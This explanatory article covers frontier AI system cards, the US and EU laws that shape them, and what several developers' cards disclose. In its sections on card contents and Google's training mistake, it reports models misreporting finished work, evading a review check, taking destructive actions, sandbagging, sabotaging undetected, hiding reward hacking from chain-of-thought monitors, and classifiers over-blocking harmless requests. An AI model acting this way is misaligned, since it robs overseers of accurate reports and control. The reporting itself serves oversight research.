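# Frontier AI system cards: what they disclose and how researchers and the public receive them

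## What a system card is and why developers publish one

A system card is the report that an AI developer publishes about a new model, usually on the day of release. It describes how the developer's staff tested the model, what the model can do, what dangers they found, and what safeguards the company added to stop the model from helping with certain tasks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, call the document a system card, while Google calls its version a model card.

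Most of the argument over system cards concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at the time of their release. A model stops being frontier in this sense once rivals overtake it. *California SB 53* (2025) instead sets a fixed threshold, defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A model above the threshold keeps its legal status as it ages, and a more efficient new model could match its capabilities while staying below the threshold. The state's Department of Technology must therefore review the definition every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027.

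### The card and the documents around it

System cards are easily confused with other documents that developers publish about their models, such as risk reports. Anthropic publishes both. Its system cards each cover one model at its release, while its risk reports assess the overall danger from all the company's models together. A card might report that a new model deceived its testers less often than its predecessor did. A risk report would consider whether the company's models as a whole, with the protections around them, could contribute to a catastrophe.

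A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user types anything, for instance on tone or on subjects to avoid. A behaviour specification is a long public document on how the developer wants its models to behave in general. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is its constitution for Claude. A system card differs from both in that it reports test results. A model can fall short of its specification in ways that the developer discovers only by testing, which is one reason to read the specification and the card together.

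### From a short sheet to a release report

System cards grew out of model cards, a much shorter format that Margaret Mitchell, then a researcher at Google, and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), first circulated in late 2018. They wanted every trained model to come with a one- to two-page document under nine headings, including intended use, training data, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats. Above all, they wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide poor results for some of them. In one example, they split the results of a smile-detection program by age and sex and found that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other groups.

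A sheet like that suits a model with one task, such as a smile detector, whose intended use can be stated in a sentence and whose error rate can be shown in a chart. A general-purpose model may write software and also answer questions about a rash, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Its developer has to test for many abilities and many kinds of misuse, so the document is longer. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, was about sixty pages long, and by 2026 some cards ran to more than two hundred.

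The change of name from "model" to "system" reflects the idea that risk lies in the whole product, from the data through the model to the interface. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising this idea, and repeats the common comparison of a model to an engine, which cannot move a car without a chassis, wheels and steering. The same model may refuse a request in a consumer chatbot with filters but answer it through a programming interface without them. Test scores for the model alone would then mislead readers about the chatbot.

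The term "system card" has never had a settled meaning. Meta has used it for 22 explanations, written for ordinary users, of the systems that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft publishes similar material as Transparency Notes. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat, who propose their own standard, complain that the lack of a common structure confuses buyers trying to compare products. The complaint holds regardless of their proposal, because two documents with the same title may have almost no headings in common.

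### What the documents are for

A card serves several purposes at once, for readers who want different things from it.

In the older literature, customers are the main audience. A bank or hospital that plans to build on a model needs to know which uses the developer considers out of bounds, how reliable the model is on the relevant subjects, and where it tends to fail. Sidhpurwala and colleagues regard the list of known weaknesses as perhaps the most useful part for these customers, who can respond by adding filters or having a person check the output. An individual chatbot user mostly needs to know whether the chatbot will help and whether to believe it, and a two-hundred-page document is a poor way to find out.

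Researchers want to check the developer's claims, and a score alone is not enough for that. They also need to know how the testers prompted the model, how many attempts it got, which tools it had and how the testers graded the answers. They can check the claims only to the extent that the developer includes these details in the card, but each one lengthens the card with material that customers would rather skip.

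The card also records the decision to release a model. Large developers have written their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which require stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities. Before a release, staff test whether the model has crossed one of the policy's thresholds, and the company uses the card to report the result and explain why it went ahead. Management can use this record when approving the release, and anyone can later use it to check the decision against the policy. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published framework now faces a fine. However, the developer writes the framework itself and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

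Developers also seem to use system cards for promotion, though this has to be inferred from the cards' timing and content. They publish the card alongside the launch announcement and often include the model's scores on tests of ability, sometimes next to competitors' scores. The safety chapters can also help sell a model. A finding that it is alarmingly good at breaking into computers is also evidence that it is good at computing, and a long, careful treatment of risk reassures corporate buyers. This doesn't make the findings false, but it gives the developer an interest in how they come across.

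Legal compliance is the newest purpose, and the reader there is a regulator or a state attorney general.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should base their disclosures on who will read them and what those readers have to decide. Investors allocate capital, so they need to know about threats to a company's finances. Governments need evidence about effects on society and the economy, and civil society groups need evidence about effects on people. AI researchers need information that helps them plan work on safety and security. Allison-Hope and Wallace write that a benchmark score may help a researcher or a customer but is unlikely to mean much to an investor or a policymaker. They conclude that "Not all of these needs will be satisfied in a single report". They also ask AI companies to follow the example of financial and sustainability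 reporting by covering the same topics with the same methods each year, on a predictable schedule, and in a form that allows comparison between companies.

The two draw on decades of work in corporate reporting and offer no data on how people use system cards. They also have a stake in the matter, since Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted disclosure recommendations for companies, and Allison-Hope counts it among his clients. Their diagnosis still fits the documents well. Developers publish a card whenever they release a model, and they change their tests as models outgrow the old ones. Changing the tests is scientifically defensible, but it makes cards hard to compare from year to year. The American statutes also encourage the single large document, because a developer can meet its publication duty for a new model by including the required items in its system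 card.

### What the law requires

American developers published cards by choice until SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. The act covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Such a developer must post what the act calls a transparency report on its website before or at the moment it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The basic contents would nearly fit on a postcard:

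- the developer's website and a way for a person to contact it
- the model's release date, the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses, and any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on use

Large frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They must also publish the framework and review it every year.

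What the act requires developers to disclose depends largely on its definition of catastrophic risk. California's legislature limited the term to a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes bias, bad medical advice to one patient at a time, and over-refusal, which is a model's habit of declining harmless requests. The act also doesn't require developers to publish a system prompt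 or a behaviour specification. Developers choose to include most of the material in a two-hundred-page card.

To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. A company can therefore use a powerful model internally for months without having to publish a card. If it is a large developer, it must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, as are the reports of critical safety incidents that developers must file within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

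Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, so far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule would not cover an inflated coding score. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that publishes nothing would violate the act but not risk this fine.

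New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports required by New York and California as identical. The transparency report requirements match almost word for word, but the framework requirements differ slightly. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The laws differ more on incident reporting, fines and rulemaking. In New York,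 developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and fines rise to $3 million after a first violation. The office can also consider further publication requirements by regulation, so New York's list may grow without a new statute.

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. The law's distinctive feature is a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed bill, printed before final passage, gives the auditor access to unredacted material and requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the findings within 30 days (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor checks compliance with the disclosure rules, a narrower question than whether a model is safe. The law takes effect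 on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The European Union balances public and confidential material differently. Its AI Act places the heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can show compliance by signing a voluntary code of practice, and those that don't sign must meet the same legal obligations by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

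That chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commits signatories to a "Model Report" that asks for far more than the American summaries. It must contain:

- a detailed justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable, with the conditions under which that justification would fail
- all test results relevant to those risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
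- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- a behaviour specification, including the principles the model should follow, how it should rank competing instructions, the topics it should refuse and the system prompt

The Model Report, which contains close to what an outside researcher would want, goes to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. Signatories must submit it by the time the model reaches the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days to send the full report. Signatories must generally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. The public receives less. The code calls for signatories to publish summarised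 versions of the framework and Model Report only if, and only as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material. The Act also requires a public summary of the content used for training. Providers also prepare documentation for companies that build products on their models, under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*.

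The European duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall took effect on 2 August 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
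|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of models with systemic risk; the reporting terms below bind those that sign the code |
| From when | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Public | Transparency report for each model; large developers' framework and risk summaries | The same | Summaries of the framework and Model Report where necessary for systemic risk; summary of training content |
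| Regulator only | Large developers' summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports, normally within 15 days | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Full Model Report, with behaviour specification and system prompt |

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the American rules are. Davis Wright Tremaine sees "a de facto national compliance standard", while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. The first description is more accurate for system cards, since one document can satisfy the model-by-model publication rules in all three states. The states' rules differ on incident deadlines, audits and fines.

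People also disagree about whether publication should be the main requirement. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study of the three laws, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft under negotiation in September 2026 that would go further, giving AI companies a legal duty of care and letting the federal government stop the release of a model it judged unsafe. The draft would also override state AI laws, and SB 53 already says it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

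## What a card contains, read section by section

Anthropic's 319-page *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published with the model's release on 9 June 2026, covers most of the subjects that developers now include in their cards. The two names refer to two configurations of one model, with the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds). Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers, separate programs that flag requests on restricted subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers flagged requests instead, which Anthropic calls fallback. Mythos 5 lacks these safeguards, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners who defend critical software.

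Anthropic labels each result as a test of Mythos 5, which shows what the underlying model can do, or of Fable 5, which shows what an ordinary customer gets. A reader who skips the label can easily mistake one kind of result for the other.

| Part of the card | Pages | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Front matter | 11 | Changelog, executive summary, contents |
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, usage rules, new safeguards, outside testing |
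| Catastrophic-risk tests | 42 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, danger from the model's own misconduct |
| Cyber | 12 | Skill at exploiting software flaws, strength of the safeguards |
| Harmful and harmless requests | 18 | Refusals, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agents | 11 | Misuse of agents and attacks on them |
| Alignment | 119 | Whether the model behaves as its developer intends |
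| Model welfare | 34 | The model's apparent preferences and its view of its situation |
| Capabilities | 56 | Scores on tests of coding, science, office work and much else |
| Appendix | 13 | Welfare interview results, a blocklist for one benchmark |

### From training data to test scores

Anthropic describes how it made the model in less than a page. It trained the model on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, after removing duplicates and filtering. Its web crawler does not access password-protected pages. Anthropic discloses little else. *Behold Mythos!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The 2019 proposal for model cards gave training data its own heading, but it is now among the least detailed parts of a very long document.

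A few sentences in the introduction are probably there because the law requires them. Anthropic notes that Claude is multilingual and produces only text, and tells readers where to find the usage policy and support page. These items closely match the basic list that California's SB 53 requires for every new frontier model. Anthropic also names its Irish subsidiary as the provider in the European Economic Area.

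The introduction also describes the new classifiers, which cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the building of frontier AI models, and attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). App users see a notice when Opus 4.8 takes over. Customers using the main programming interface get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback themselves. Anthropic admits that it put the classifiers' robustness and coverage first to launch sooner, and that their precision still needs work, so it expected them to block some harmless requests too.

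The 42 pages on catastrophic risk follow from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff document their findings, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. One threshold concerns whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress. Automated tests are no longer enough to decide whether a model has crossed this threshold, because recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them.

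Anthropic relies instead on its staff's experience of working with the model, and illustrates it with a sample of 886 everyday uses. Claude itself searched the transcripts for problems. In 41 cases the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't, and in nine it had worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case it tried to record its own code as a human's to avoid a second review, but a permission check stopped it. The examples are candid and specific, but they are less useful for comparing the model with people because Anthropic gives no matching error rate for its engineers.

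The evidence on acceleration is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one capability index, on which Mythos 5 scored 161.3, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Claude Mythos Preview, previously its most capable model. Anthropic interprets the modest gain as a sign that progress has not sped up further. It also says internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research show no sustained doubling of pace, but readers cannot check this because the measures are unpublished.

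The cyber section is twelve pages long, which is short for a subject that helps explain why the release came in two forms. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as turning a software flaw into a working attack, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because the classifiers caught the requests and Opus 4.8 answered them. The last four pages describe how the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), bug-bounty hunters, Anthropic's staff and other outside testers tried to defeat the safeguards. Anthropic concludes that breaking them is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

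The next 18 pages cover Anthropic's tests of whether the model helps with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal on subjects such as user wellbeing and political bias. A biologist can learn little from that figure about how often a classifier will interrupt their work. The model also did worse than its predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chatbot site, and plans to address it when training later models. Companies that build products on the model write their own system prompts, so their products presumably lack this fix.

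The chapter on agents covers models that use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks. Their typical weakness is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. On an external benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks seen so far. On coding and computer-use tests, it came between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

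Alignment takes up more than a third of the card. Anthropic draws on staff reports from a pilot, automated audits, tests by outsiders, and attempts to read the model's internal activity. It finds Mythos 5 roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8 and slightly less so than Mythos Preview. The model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task, and its internal activity suggests that it registers these actions as transgressions as it takes them.

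Anthropic spends the last 36 pages of that chapter on whether the earlier results can be trusted. The main worry is that a model may behave better than usual when it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic found significant rates of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, and the model did not always mention it in its written reasoning. The same pages cover sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the alignment assessment.

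The model welfare section is nearly three times as long as the cyber section. Anthropic interviewed the model about its circumstances, looked for signs of emotion in its internal activity and recorded which tasks it preferred. Mythos 5 came across as settled and content, but it repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its statements against evidence of its internal states. This was a fair request because training shapes how a model talks about itself. The 56 pages of capability scores need less interpretation. They show the model leading on a wide range of benchmarks, which is useful for marketing, but they also describe the methods in detail.

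### How Anthropic judged the biology threshold

Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team trying to develop a new weapon could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats Mythos 5, like other recent models, as having CB-1 abilities. It judges that the model falls short of CB-2, but says this is much less clear than it was for earlier models.

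The strongest evidence against that judgement came from an exercise in which Anthropic asked six biologists with doctorates to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease, a beneficial task that demanded the same kind of expertise. Each biologist worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, including two world-leading experts on the disease or on resistance to it, and the other three were general microbiologists.

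Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The expert graders estimated that people without AI would have needed 40 to 95 working days to produce such plans. Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model had made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

With only six teams, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five if all the teams had been equally good. The result is therefore poor evidence that generalists do better, though it fits Anthropic's reading that the model evened out the two groups. Because every team had the model, the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

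Other results were consistent with this. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people at predicting how well unfamiliar genetic sequences would perform, a task set by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. On another Dyno task, it stayed accurate when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data, while earlier Claude models did worse with the same data. Several experts who probed the model for dangerous help said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

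Anthropic weighed two weaknesses against this evidence. The model recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and a threshold for novel weapons depends on new ideas. Its strategic judgement was also poor. It tended to go along with the user's plan even after noticing flaws in it, and reviewers repeatedly made it revise or retract optimistic designs. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical gaps.

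Anthropic also gave two more general reasons for discounting the result. In its experience, models do better on well-defined tests than in real work. It also said that getting the best out of them takes considerable scientific and technical skill, which the crop exercise supplied by giving every biologist an expert partner. The second reason is reasonable, but it is weaker when the threat is a well-resourced team, which could hire such a partner too.

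Anthropic also lists as a limitation that it could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory. Without those tests, the danger is uncertain, because the designs might work better or worse than reviewers expected.

No single score could have determined whether the model crossed CB-2. Anthropic sets numerical cutoffs for its automated tests, but it treats the sequence tests as early indicators, and a model can pass them without crossing CB-2. The decision depends largely on how completely a model must "substitute" for an expert. Anthropic concedes that such substitution "may now be possible in a few areas". A stricter reader could argue that a few areas are enough if they are the ones that hold a weapons project back.

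Anthropic acted as if the threshold were close. It gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biological research, and planned to give vetted users access to the unrestricted abilities. It rated the catastrophic risk from new weapons as low, though higher than for any previous model and with significant uncertainty. It also warned that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining the unrestricted model, for example by stealing the weights.

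Readers can check whether this conclusion follows from the evidence Anthropic describes, but they cannot confirm the finding because Anthropic does not publish the teams' plans or the graders' marks. Some of that secrecy is clearly justified in biology.

### Corrections after publication

Anthropic revised the card twice in its first 16 days and listed the changes on its second page. Many were trivial, such as standardised spelling, a repaired link and corrected configuration names in figures. The most important change on 11 June was to the description of the safeguard against building frontier AI models, which Anthropic had altered after a dispute over a restriction hidden from users. Anthropic also deleted a footnote about the earlier version of the safeguard, but kept the welfare chapter's discussion of that version and noted that it referred to the old design.

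Until Anthropic corrected it on 25 June, the executive summary rated alignment risk as "low", while the detailed chapter rated it as "very low". Many people probably read only the summary, but anyone who compared the two passages could have found the mistake.

Errors in the tests are much harder to spot. Anthropic also admitted on 25 June that it had described a grading change that was not yet in place when it ran one of its benchmarks. Elsewhere in the card, it revised some biology scores for Opus 4.8 because tool errors it had not known about had slightly affected the original runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, includes a similar log. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. No outsider could have found these errors by reading the cards, since the wrong numbers looked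 as plausible as the right ones. To check a score, readers need to see the test's settings and records or run the test again.

The change logs mostly describe a change without reprinting the old text, so a reader who wants the original wording needs a saved copy. OpenAI, for instance, removed a comparison chart from its card "to reduce confusion", and the log doesn't show what the chart looked like.

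OpenAI also uses revisions to extend a card to new products. In late September it added appendices on two sibling models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on a line of always-on agents called dots. Anthropic tends to publish a new card instead. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 appeared on 1 September, less than three months after the card for Fable 5.

### How other developers' cards differ

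System cards have spread well beyond the three largest American developers. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns system cards into trading cards, indexes 28 system cards from nine developers, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China. The oldest is from April 2025. Meta has three entries, all from August and September 2026, and the latest is for Muse Spark 1.3.

OpenAI opens its Astra card with seven numbered findings, an easier introduction than Anthropic's long summary. The most striking is that the model is OpenAI's first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, with stronger safeguards, as its policy allows.

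OpenAI also discloses that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of misbehaviour. Astra has more control over that text and is less likely to reveal misbehaviour in it. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide.

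The Astra card describes the model's use inside OpenAI, a subject that SB 53 leaves to confidential summaries for the state. OpenAI encrypted the model's files, required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can halt its work. It paused internal projects that did not comply. The card also reports tests for users under 18, in six categories that include eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance. OpenAI discloses even less about its training data than Anthropic does, saying only that the datasets were "diverse" and that it filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

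Google puts summaries in its model cards and full results in its safety reports, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page. Anthropic's system card is a full report, so Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is a better match for it than Google's model card.

Google gives 15 pages of that report to harmful manipulation and seven to cybersecurity. Harmful manipulation is the risk that people could use a model to change others' beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways. The nearest equivalents to this material in Anthropic's Fable 5 card are short sections on influence campaigns and election integrity. Google reaches much the same conclusion as Anthropic on automated research. It finds no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI now handles some parts of the work.

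xAI sets out a narrower plan. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use, loss of control, and abilities that could serve both good and bad ends, in weapons science, cybersecurity and manipulation. xAI titles the document a system card but calls it "this model card" in the introduction. Free Systems lists a newer xAI card, for Grok 4.6, from August.

| | Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | xAI, Grok 4.20 |
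|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 | April 2026 |
| Opens with | Changelog and a summary by chapter | Changelog and seven findings | Executive summary | Statement of the risks covered |
| Notable material | 34 pages on model welfare; 36 on whether the alignment tests are reliable | Controls on internal use; tests for users under 18; a decline in monitorability | 15 pages on manipulation; effects of a training penalty | Manipulation alongside weapons and cyber |

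Model welfare is the clearest example of a subject that one developer covers at length and others leave out of their main account. It is not among OpenAI's seven findings or in xAI's statement of scope. Each developer also measures danger on its own scale. OpenAI's "Critical" and Anthropic's "CB-2" are defined in separate company policies, and neither can be converted into the other. OpenAI warns that even scores from its own earlier cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones.

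Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share a system card. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, cites the card for the test methods, which readers need to interpret the headline scores. For example, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects, at its high-effort setting. Unless a note states otherwise, the page's scores are for the model with its safeguards on, which makes them a better guide to what customers will get than scores without safeguards.

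### Google's report of its own training mistake

Monitoring a chain of thought works only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing. If a developer penalises a model for reasoning openly about cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explained that Google had accidentally applied such a penalty in one training run, when a penalty for taking shortcuts fell on the model's written reasoning. They cited this as an example of why Google does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

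The Argon safety report gives figures on reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. During the training run, features of the model's answers associated with hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who monitored only those words would have thought the problem was fading. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

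Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate, which suggests that the penalty had made the model stop mentioning them in the first run. The evidence is only a small run and one comparison. The run was not part of any production model, so the admission did Google little harm, and it supported a practice Google already recommends. Even so, the numbers are useful to other developers, who could easily make the same mistake.

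They also suggest caution in reading other cards, because a drop in suspicious reasoning may come from a better-behaved model or from one that has learned to write less about what it does. OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If those flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be due to Astra writing less there about what it does. OpenAI added a related warning to its card on 9 September, telling readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the limits of its monitoring.

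Some weaknesses become known only after a card is published. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, turned out to have unusually strong control over its chain of thought. Nobody knew this at release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

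## Comparisons of many cards, and the record of late or missing ones

Readers need to compare a card with others to tell whether its omissions are unusual. For example, Anthropic says almost nothing about its training data, which looks worse if its rivals publish theirs. Several groups of researchers have therefore compared many developers, usually by drawing up a checklist and counting the items each developer covers. Some of their rankings disagree sharply, mostly because the groups used different checklists and looked for the answers in different places.

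### A hundred questions for thirteen companies

The longest-running of these comparisons is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other American universities. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards. The last 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

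The standard for a point is fairly strict. A company that describes its model as capable of "text generation" gets no point, because it must name the abilities it specifically trained the model for. A test counts as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and the prompts.

The team asked 23 companies to write a report answering every question, and seven did. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team wrote the report itself from public material. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part, so the average score may make the industry look better than it is. Two people scored each of the 1,300 answers independently. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their scores and could correct or add to the record, which raised the average by almost ten points.

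The final average was 40.69 out of 100, and the companies fell into three groups.

| Group | Companies and scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66 | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 15 |

In one passage, Wan and colleagues give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but their published average matches the figures in the table.

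The companies disclosed least about what went into their models, averaging 9.2 of 34 points. They did better on use after release, averaging 17.8 of 36, largely because most companies publish usage rules anyway. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This matters to readers of system cards because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

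The answers on risk are the most relevant to system cards. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good ability scores help sell a model, while a published risk could be used against the company in court. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, and only IBM gave outsiders enough detail to repeat its risk tests.

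Companies gave different reasons for not answering. Anthropic responded to 27 questions by saying the information was proprietary. Google declined to answer 30 and sometimes gave more specific reasons. It argued that details of its training data could help someone poison that data, and that figures for computing power, combined with other facts, could help rivals or attackers work out its methods. It also pointed out that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact.

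Wan and colleagues doubt that competition forces companies to be this secretive, since IBM earned all 34 points on inputs. But disclosure is easier for IBM than for Google. IBM told the team that its model had cost about $10 million, and rivals at the frontier presumably have little to learn from how it was built. IBM also sells mainly to businesses, as do Writer and AI21 Labs. Wan and colleagues think business customers demand more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

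Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports the new average, which is down from 58 a year earlier. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The team replaced 55 of the questions, left only nine untouched, and added four companies that all scored low. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. Companies were also less willing to help. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of those contacted in 2025 agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024.

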